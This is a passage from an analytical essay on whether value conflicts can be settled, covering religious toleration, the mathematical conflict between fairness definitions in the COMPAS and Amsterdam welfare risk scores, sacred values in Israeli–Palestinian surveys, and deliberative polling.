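Evidence about performance can inform the dispute over political appointees but probably not end it. The political scientist David Lewis found in 2007 that programmes run by political appointees got lower marks in the Bush administration's own reviews than those run by career managers. Someone who cares most about democratic control could accept his finding and still want more appointees.

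Kaufman's account fits these events only loosely. The shifts he described took decades, while Schedule F was created, revoked and reinstated in less than five years as the presidency changed parties. The Brownlow committee also wanted to extend the merit system while strengthening the president, so executive leadership need not reduce neutral competence. Kaufman's account is hard to disprove because his three values are so broad that almost any reform would move towards one of them. The return of the same complaints over two centuries is better evidence for it than any single event that fits the pattern.

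### Religious war and toleration

In sixteenth-century Europe, the conflict of values between Catholics and Protestants seemed hopeless. Each side believed that the other's errors could send people to hell, so a ruler who allowed false worship seemed to be letting souls perish. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let princes in the Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe, choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. It did not cover Calvinists, and it left disputes about church property that helped bring on the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. Historians' estimates of the Empire's population loss range from about 15% to more than a third. Religion was not the war's only cause, since Catholic France fought on the same side as Protestant Sweden.

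The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 without deciding which faith was true. Each side gave up the chance of total victory in return for protection from the other. The settlement recognised Calvinists and used the situation in 1624 to determine who could worship where and who owned which church property. A prince who changed his religion could no longer force his subjects to follow him. In the Empire's assembly, Catholics and Protestants would discuss religious questions separately and then negotiate, so neither could outvote the other.

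In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), the philosopher John Locke gave a reason for religious tolerance that did not depend on fear of another war. He argued that force can make people attend a church but cannot make them believe, so compulsion saves nobody. The clergyman Jonas Proast replied that moderate force could at least make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Locke answered that every ruler thinks his own religion is true, so a general permission to use force would support false religions as readily as the true one. This reply is stronger than his original argument, because a Catholic and a Protestant can both accept it without agreeing on whose religion is true.

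Toleration spread slowly and sometimes went backwards. France had granted its Protestants limited rights in the Edict of Nantes in 1598, but Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, and perhaps 200,000 of them fled. England's Toleration Act of 1689 left out Catholics, who could not sit in Parliament until 1829. Locke himself would not have tolerated atheists.

Western European governments no longer fight over which church everyone must attend, partly because of these rules and partly because fewer people now think salvation depends on it. But people still disagree about how far believers may opt out of rules that apply to everyone else. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Maryland school district had to let religious parents withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. In December it told a lower court to reconsider, in light of that ruling, a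 challenge by Amish families and schools to New York's vaccine mandate. The dispute over religious exemptions therefore now also affects efforts to control measles.

### What makes a settlement last

Whether a settlement lasts is a separate question from whether the problem was solvable. Toleration has lasted for centuries without resolving the disagreement behind it, while measles returned after 26 years even though the vaccine still works. How long a settlement lasts depends partly on how many people have to keep cooperating. Once a chemical company has converted its factories, nobody has to persuade it again every year, but Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, and nearly all of them need to be vaccinated. Countries could stop vaccinating the public against smallpox, though, because health workers had eradicated it worldwide by 1980 and no infected people remained to bring it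 back.

A settlement is also safer when no single person can undo it. Louis XIV could revoke the Edict of Nantes by himself, just as Trump could create Schedule F and Biden could abolish it. The Pendleton Act's examination system has been harder to remove because a president needs Congress to repeal a law, although he can still narrow the law's protections. DuPont had little reason to campaign for the return of CFCs after investing in the substitutes. Opponents of vaccine mandates, by contrast, have no similar stake in keeping measles away, since their own children benefit as long as enough other parents vaccinate theirs.

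Even a good settlement needs people to look for violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen although production was supposed to have stopped. They traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially. At their November 2026 meeting, however, the parties to the Montreal Protocol could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Success can also make people less vigilant. Most American parents have never seen a child with measles, so the risks of the vaccine may seem more real to them than those of the disease.

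### The problem of hindsight

These problems are much easier to label as solvable or perennial now than they were at the time. In the early 1980s American scientists cut their estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay for them. A sensible observer could have concluded that societies would always have to trade some ozone for cheap refrigeration. In 2001 the same observer might have called measles in the United States permanently solved.

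People can also change the label after the fact. If a solved problem returns, someone can say it concealed a value conflict all along, and if an old conflict ends, someone can say it was never perennial. The distinction then fits any outcome, so it has no predictive value. To guard against this, people need to state in advance what would change their minds. For example, they could commit to no longer calling reading a solvable problem if ten more states copy Mississippi and see no improvement.

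Anyone who picks five histories to illustrate a distinction will tend to pick ones that fit it well. Such cases can show that a certain kind of success or relapse is possible, but not how common it is. A fairer test would be to take every problem on a government's agenda in, say, 1950, have people who don't know the outcomes label each one solvable or perennial, and then check what happened.

An old problem may also be solvable but not yet solved, as typhoid once was. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be perennial or solvable, and that a solvable problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year. A solvable problem would then have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, so after a century without success, the chance that the problem is solvable falls from 50% to about 27%. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, it falls to just under 48%. How strongly persistence suggests that a problem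 is perennial therefore depends on how likely people were to find a solution if there was one.

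## What fair risk scores show about engineering a value conflict

A problem's age is weak evidence that it is perennial. Occasionally someone can offer stronger evidence by proving that no design will give every side what it asks for. Researchers did this in 2016 for a dispute about the scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

### The dispute over COMPAS

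COMPAS is a commercial risk score made by a company then called Northpointe. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire when they arrived in jail, and the software rated their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation tested the scores in 2016. Its reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, then searched court and jail records to see who had reoffended, meaning they were arrested again within two years. The reporters had enough information on 7,214 people, and counted any score above 4 as higher risk.

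| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. The company considered the score fair because it was equally accurate for both groups, with about six in ten flagged defendants in each going on to reoffend.

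Each side had a sensible definition of fairness. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, and would resent a higher chance because of race. A judge needs a flag to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for defendants of every race. If flagged Black defendants reoffended less often than flagged white ones, the judge would have a reason to start taking race into account.

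The company also accused the reporters of technical errors, and they had made at least one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did, which made reoffending look more common than it was. Correcting this barely changes the gap in mistaken flags, so the dispute did not depend on it.

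### Why the two definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the disagreement to an equation that links four quantities:

- The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags.
- *Precision*, *v*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score flags anyway.

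In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags *dpN* of them. For every *v* correct flags there are 1 − *v* wrong ones, so the score wrongly flags *dpN* × (1 − *v*)/*v* people. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*

If the detection rate and precision are the same in two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose a court scores two groups of 100 people each. In each group it flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

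| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Other people flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Precision | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Yet the court flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend.

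The court could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 24 more people in group B. A flag in that group would then be right only 27% of the time, and nobody in group A would be better off. Alternatively, it could flag far fewer people in group A. Lowering that group's false positive rate to 10% while keeping precision at 60% would reduce its detection rate from 60% to 15%. The court would then miss most of the reoffenders it used to catch, and their victims would suffer as a result.

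The same arithmetic explains most of the gap in Broward County. If Black defendants had reoffended at the same rate as white defendants, and the score's precision and detection rate for them had not changed, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 45%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. They wanted a score to be *calibrated* in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and the same for people who do not reoffend. They showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

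This follows from simple algebra. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). In group A, where *p* is 0.5, *y* = 1 − *x*. In group B, where *p* is 0.2, *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so every reoffender must score 100% and everyone else 0%.

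*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) compares incompatibilities of this kind to Arrow's theorem about voting.

### What the proofs take for granted

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds no matter how the scores are produced or why the base rates differ. They point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so a county could not escape it by replacing COMPAS with a panel of experts.

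But the proofs assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. ProPublica counted arrests, and the police do not catch everyone who commits a crime. If they arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%, and the conflict between the definitions is smaller than it looks. A score calibrated against arrests would also overstate how likely Black defendants are to commit crimes. This part of the dispute is about facts, so better data could help settle it.

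The outcome must also be yes or no. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an example in which an imperfect prediction of a quantity satisfies its versions of all the conditions, even though the groups have different averages. This may help a government that predicts incomes or medical costs, but not a court that wants to know whether someone will reoffend.

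Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply the conditions at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that yes-or-no decisions based on a calibrated score can sometimes have equal error rates. But Chouldechova's equation still applies to those decisions, so a flag would be correct more often in one group than in the other.

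The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness does not require meeting both definitions. He imagined people who each carry a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a forecaster who predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. The forecaster treats everyone alike and uses the best possible information. But if the people are split between two rooms with different mixes of coins, the rooms can have different false positive rates. Hedden concluded that unequal error rates do not show that a prediction is unfair, and that calibration is the only usual statistical criterion that fairness might require.

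If Hedden is right, the company had the better definition of fairness. But someone could accept that the forecaster was fair and still object to how the county uses the scores, because they think it wrong for harmless people in one group to face twice the risk of being detained by mistake.

### How large the conflict is in practice

Definitions that conflict in theory may come close to agreeing on real data. One worry was that any attempt at fairness would make predictions much less accurate. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this in four settings where there was not enough help for everyone who needed it:

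- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador wanted to help students at risk of dropping out, and the researchers looked for the 10,000 at highest risk in one region.
- DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for classrooms, might have been able to assist 1,000 appeals that were likely to fail.

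The researchers trained models on older records and tested them on later ones. Unadjusted models found a much larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In Johnson County, for example, the detection rate was about 50% higher for white people. The researchers then gave each group its own cutoff so the detection rates matched, keeping the total number of places the same. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting.

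Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that making the scores fairer reduced accuracy so little because places were scarce. When a programme can take only the people with the highest scores, many of those just below the cutoff also need help, so swapping a few people between groups wastes few places. A court that flags nearly half of all defendants may lose more accuracy. They also equalised only one measure, so they showed that fairness can be compatible with accuracy, not that two definitions of fairness are compatible with each other. Separate cutoffs also mean that two people with the same score can get different treatment because of their group, which some people consider unfair in itself.

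Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined the conflict between definitions of fairness in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argued that in practice two rates rarely need to match exactly, and that a difference of 5 percentage points would often be acceptable. They used a computer to search five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans, for lists of people on which false positive rates, false negative rates and precision were all nearly equal across groups. The search found suitable lists for 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and group they tried.

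The size of the gap in base rates did not fully predict where the search failed. For one German exam, 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome, and no list of any length worked. In data on New Yorkers' travel times, the gap between racial groups was slightly larger, but the rates were closer to 50% and many lists worked.

Bell and colleagues had a computer choose people whose outcomes were already known, so they showed that fair lists exist but not that a model could produce one before the outcomes are known. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) raise this objection in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* and partly answer it. They start with an ordinary predictive model and set cutoffs for each group, sometimes using a lottery to choose between two cutoffs. On the COMPAS data and on American income data, they made the share of people flagged,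 the error rates and the precision all approximately equal across groups, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. An approximate settlement is therefore available even for COMPAS, where the dispute began, if both sides accept small differences, cutoffs that depend on race and perhaps a lottery.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a formula for how much unfairness must remain. The departures from calibration and from equal average scores, suitably weighted, must add up to at least the gap between the base rates multiplied by the score's average error. With an average error of 0.4, the 30-point gap between groups A and B requires a total of at least 12 points. Broward County's 12-point gap would require only about 5, which helps to explain why a tolerance of a few points can make such a difference.

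More accurate predictions reduce the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin show that, for a score calibrated over the whole population, the net total of the different kinds of unfairness equals the score's mean squared error times a measure of how unevenly the groups are divided between people with and without the outcome. Halving the squared error therefore halves the total. In their experiments, many other fixes mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and fixes that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

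A court that uses an inaccurate risk score is therefore inside the trade-off frontier, so a more accurate score could help both the defendant and the judge. COMPAS's predictions were wrong for about a third of the defendants in Broward County. Nobody knows how much of that error better data could remove, because whether someone reoffends depends partly on events that happen after the score is given.

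### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of their cases. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people, be right more often and save €2.4 million a year.

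After the national scandal over childcare benefits, the city took unusual care. It chose a type of model that people can inspect, limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid indirect clues to ethnicity, such as postcodes. It consulted its data protection officer, outside academics and the accounting firm Deloitte, listed the model in a public register, and tested its caseworkers for bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

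None of this told the city which definition of fairness to use. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged, among those whose applications were in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |
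| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants, and on the last it looks biased against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

When the city tried the model on recent applications, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The engineers then retrained the model with different weights on past cases, for example giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had made serious errors and more to those who had not. The new model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, but the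 gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became less fair to parents.

An accurate enough model could narrow both gaps, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this sort of trade-off between definitions of fairness mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting old cases did not make the model accurate enough to narrow both.

From June to August 2023, the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of its earlier bias.

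Some of these failures look like ordinary engineering problems. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's cutoff was probably too low, and the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications. The impossibility theorem does not explain it, since the city was trying to satisfy only one definition of fairness.

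### The objections of welfare recipients

The city presented its plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In response to their comments, the city dropped some variables, including age. The council still opposed the project after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it asked the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was "disproportionate" and affected people's fundamental rights.

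Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that the existing system discriminated too, as the council had always said. But she and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They wanted benefits that kept up with the cost of living, less paperwork and less suspicion. An unbiased Smart Check would have addressed only one of their complaints. Safeguards may do little to change such views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

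In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. His staff had wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The model's errors were easier to measure than the caseworkers', and a politician would have had to defend them in public.

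### What is left for politics

COMPAS is an unusually clean test of whether a dispute would survive agreement on the facts. Both sides used the same records, and neither had to deny the other's main percentages. They disagreed because they wanted different things from a fair score. The proofs then showed that no score can fully satisfy both sides when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, so no company can honestly promise a court both equal error rates and equal precision under those conditions. Researchers can also tell a court how large the conflict is in its own data.

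They can't tell it which mistakes matter most. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest worrying about the people a model misses when a flag brings help, and about the people it wrongly flags when a flag brings punishment. That is sensible, but it leaves out the victims of defendants whom a court wrongly releases. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone else. Anyone who picks a figure in that range has to judge how bad it is to jail a harmless person, and politicians who leave the choice to a software company are letting the company make that judgment.

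Governments can also try to change the base rates, which engineers have to take as given when they design a score. Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud. In Amsterdam, where an investigation can end with just a request to correct the paperwork, a simpler application form might have prevented some of the errors that Smart Check was meant to find. The Participation Council would probably have supported a simpler form.

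## Whether information, payment or deliberation can settle a value conflict

Mathematicians have shown that courts cannot avoid every kind of mistake, so courts still have to choose which mistakes matter most. People who disagree about such a choice have to live under the same answer. Governments therefore try to settle the disagreement by informing people, compensating the losers or getting both sides to talk.

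Information, payment and deliberation can each change people's opinions, or lead them to accept a compromise, without ending the conflict. Catholics and Protestants accepted a compromise at Westphalia in 1648 while keeping their opinions. A conflict over values ends only when hardly anyone wants to reopen it, which in western Europe took much longer. Most experiments measure opinions because a survey can do that quickly, and it is easy to mistake a change of opinion for a settlement.

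Information can change minds about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. An AI model argued against the theory with some of them and discussed an unrelated subject with the rest. The arguments cut belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Such arguments might help in disputes that rest partly on false beliefs, such as the one over measles vaccines, but they would not help with parents who object to compulsion itself.

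### Offering money for a sacred value

Economists usually recommend compensating people who lose from a policy. This works only if there is some amount of compensation the losers would accept. Someone who holds a *sacred value* refuses to trade it for any amount of money or other material benefit.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested what happens when somebody makes such an offer anyway. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Participants read hypothetical peace deals that required a painful concession from their own side. A random third read the deal alone, another third read it with an added material benefit, and the rest read a version in which the other side also gave up something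 it held sacred, in a way designed to have no practical value. The researchers ran two experiments with each population, and the table shows one from each.

| Participants | The deal | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
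| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel and get a state | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up the West Bank, which it regards as its own by sacred right |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem and get a state | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally renounces its sacred claim to the West Bank |

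In two of the other experiments, the benefit was a life free of violence instead of money.

All the participants opposed the concessions, but some would have refused them however much their people stood to gain. The researchers classed these people as holding the issue sacred. This group made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but increased both among people who did. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) explain that such people take the offer as an insult, as most parents would if a stranger offered to buy their child.

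Symbolic concessions made people who held the issue sacred less hostile. They multiplied the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust by 0.518, the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 0.25, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack by 0.519. If 40% of the students would have been intensely angry at the deal alone, for example, a multiplier of 0.518 would lower that to about 26%. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so people probably weren't just responding to better prospects of peace.

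Ginges and colleagues give no comparable multipliers for the harm done by payments, only graphs and significance tests. They used one-tailed tests, which count an effect only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Even so, the effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' average support for violence had a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

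The researchers randomly assigned the deals but not people's beliefs about the land. People who hold land sacred may also be more religious or less trusting, so the experiments are good evidence that payment angered these people but weaker evidence that sacredness was the reason. Whether people call a value sacred can also change. In *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012) gave 56 Americans a list of values and asked which ones they would not give up for money. Those who had first answered questions about their religious practice called about 16 of the values sacred on average, compared with 13.5 for the others.

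Nobody in the peace experiments had to turn down real money, but Atran and Axelrod describe a case where people did. The Lakota Sioux, many of them very poor, have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the United States took in 1877. *The price of your soul* describes a laboratory auction in which people could earn up to $100 by signing a statement that contradicted one of their beliefs. Signing did not bind them to anything, but most people refused to sell some of their beliefs.

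### Replications and awkward results

Sheikh, Ginges and Atran report in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that studies in Iran, Indonesia and India found the backfire effect again. Each study had at least one author from the original team, so they are not fully independent checks.

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reported mixed results. The researchers recruited 1,418 Iranians online, most of them men with degrees, and showed them a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others threatened new sanctions if it refused. Among the roughly 14% of participants who held nuclear energy sacred, both the money and the threats lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. But when the researchers asked 579 other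 people about nuclear weapons instead, neither money nor threats backfired. Only 75 of them held the weapons sacred, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, people who say no benefit would be enough do not always react badly to an offer.

Conversely, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran report that in the earlier experiments, offering material benefits in exchange for the right of return backfired even among Palestinians who did not class that right as sacred. A negotiator therefore could not use the survey question to tell who would welcome a payment.

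A more recent poll suggests that money sometimes sways opponents of a peace deal as much as recognition does. In July 2024, the *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University, asked people whether various promises would make them more likely to support a two-state peace package. Among Palestinians who opposed the package, 40% said yes to money, homes and land for refugees, and 37% to an Israeli acknowledgement of their historic links to the land. Among Israeli Jews who opposed it, 46% said yes to compensation for Jews who had to leave Arab countries, and 46% to Palestinian recognition of Israel as the state of the Jewish people.

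These figures do not refute the experiments, because the pollsters asked people to predict their own reactions, whereas the experimenters compared randomly chosen groups. Unlike a payment for giving up Jerusalem, compensation for a lost home can also look like an admission of wrongdoing. The same sum might therefore calm people or enrage them, depending on what they think it is for.

Atran's review *What Sustains Wars* (2025) defends the idea of sacred values against critics who call them "pseudo-sacred" because people will trade them for something important enough, such as many lives. Atran replies that fighters in real wars give up their lives and even their families for such values. Such sacrifices show how strongly people can hold a value, but not that they would never trade it for another. Atran accepted in his 2007 paper that people can weigh one sacred value against another, which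 leaves room for bargaining.

### Describing a forbidden trade differently

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people react when somebody puts a price on a sacred value. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in which 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy. In one version the alternative was to save the hospital money, and in another to save a different child. Participants thought better of a director who took a long time to choose between the two children. But when the choice was between Johnny and the money, they disapproved of a director who deliberated for long, even if he then saved Johnny.

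Hospitals make choices like this whenever they set a budget. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with such trades once somebody describes them as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. The director could say that the million dollars would pay for other children's treatment. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives the example of presenting a market in organs as the only way to save lives. Supporters of paying kidney donors make a similar argument.

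Tetlock's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people never bargain over sacred values, but they are more consistent with the Israeli and Palestinian experiments than they first appear. In both sets of studies, people objected to trading something sacred for money and were more willing to trade it for something else sacred.

Reframing is honest if the new description is true. If the hospital would really spend the money on other children, the director has corrected a misunderstanding. If the money would go on a new lobby, he has tricked people into accepting a trade they would otherwise reject, and they may withdraw their consent when they find out. Even an honest description will not persuade some people, including those who oppose organ sales on principle.

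### Compromises that leave the disagreement alone

People can make a deal without agreeing about values. The philosopher Toby Ord calls some of these deals "moral trade". Suppose Anna cares most about animals and Bill cares most about poverty. Bill agrees to stop eating meat if Anna gives part of her salary to a charity for the poor. Each thinks the bargain makes the world better, though neither has changed their mind about what matters most. The trade works because they disagree, but each must also trust the other to keep the bargain.

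Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, looked for deals like this between Israelis and Palestinians. In spring 2022 they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace agreements alongside the status quo. Each agreement either changed or kept the existing arrangement on each of eight issues, including settlements, Jerusalem, water and prisoners, which gives 256 (2⁸) possible agreements. Each participant ranked only eight of them. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each public valued each change, then added up the values of the changes in every agreement.

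They estimated that both publics preferred 55 of the 256 agreements to the status quo. The one with the highest joint gain had four changes:

- Palestinians would recognise Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people.
- People and goods would move freely between Israel, the West Bank and Gaza.
- Everyone could visit the holy sites.
- Both sides would release an agreed number of prisoners.

This agreement would not change the settlements, military control of the West Bank, the status of Jerusalem or the division of water. It might improve many people's lives, but it leaves out the issues that Israelis and Palestinians have fought over for generations.

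The method also assumes that people can trade one issue against another, but holders of sacred values say they will not. A minority may fight an agreement that is acceptable on average, and a quarter of Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. Israelis who had suffered from the violence, or knew somebody who had, would accept only about a quarter as many agreements as other Israelis. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 and the war in Gaza, so fewer agreements may be acceptable today.

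### Getting people to talk

Fellow citizens may be able to change people's minds where money cannot, but the evidence is divided. In a small study of about 30 supporters of a group allied to Al Qaeda, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports that participants became less willing to fight and die for a value, whether sacred or ordinary, after learning that their peers were less willing than they were. However, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran found in a survey of 1,200 Palestinians that people who held an issue sacred were harder to influence in this way.

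Deliberative polling is a more open way to try to change minds. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment, while a comparison group answered the same surveys without attending.

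In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report large shifts towards the other party's position after deliberation. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to come legally fell from nearly 80% to about 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Members of the two parties also came to dislike each other less.

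Participants read, listened to experts and met their opponents all in the same weekend, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from talking. People willing to spend four days discussing politics may also be unusually open to persuasion. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up the participants a year later in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* They found that participants voted differently from the comparison group and attributed this to greater civic engagement. This lasting effect on voting is not evidence that Republicans and Democrats stayed closer together on immigration.

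Discussion can also drive people apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie arranged discussions of climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in two Colorado cities. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Agreement within each group increased, so someone who looked at only one city would have called the exercise a success. Fishkin uses mixed groups, moderators and balanced briefing papers partly to prevent such polarization.

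Ireland used deliberation on one of the hardest value conflicts, abortion. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a judge met over several months in 2016 and 2017 to consider the country's constitutional ban. Of the members who voted, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly helped politicians act on a question they had avoided for years, and the losing side accepted that it had lost a fair vote. But a third of voters had voted to keep the ban, and campaigners on both sides still want to change the law that replaced it.

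### An AI that drafts common ground

A four-day meeting for 500 people is expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind tried using AI to do some of the work. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe their system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who discuss a question freely and as equals can reach a reasoned agreement.

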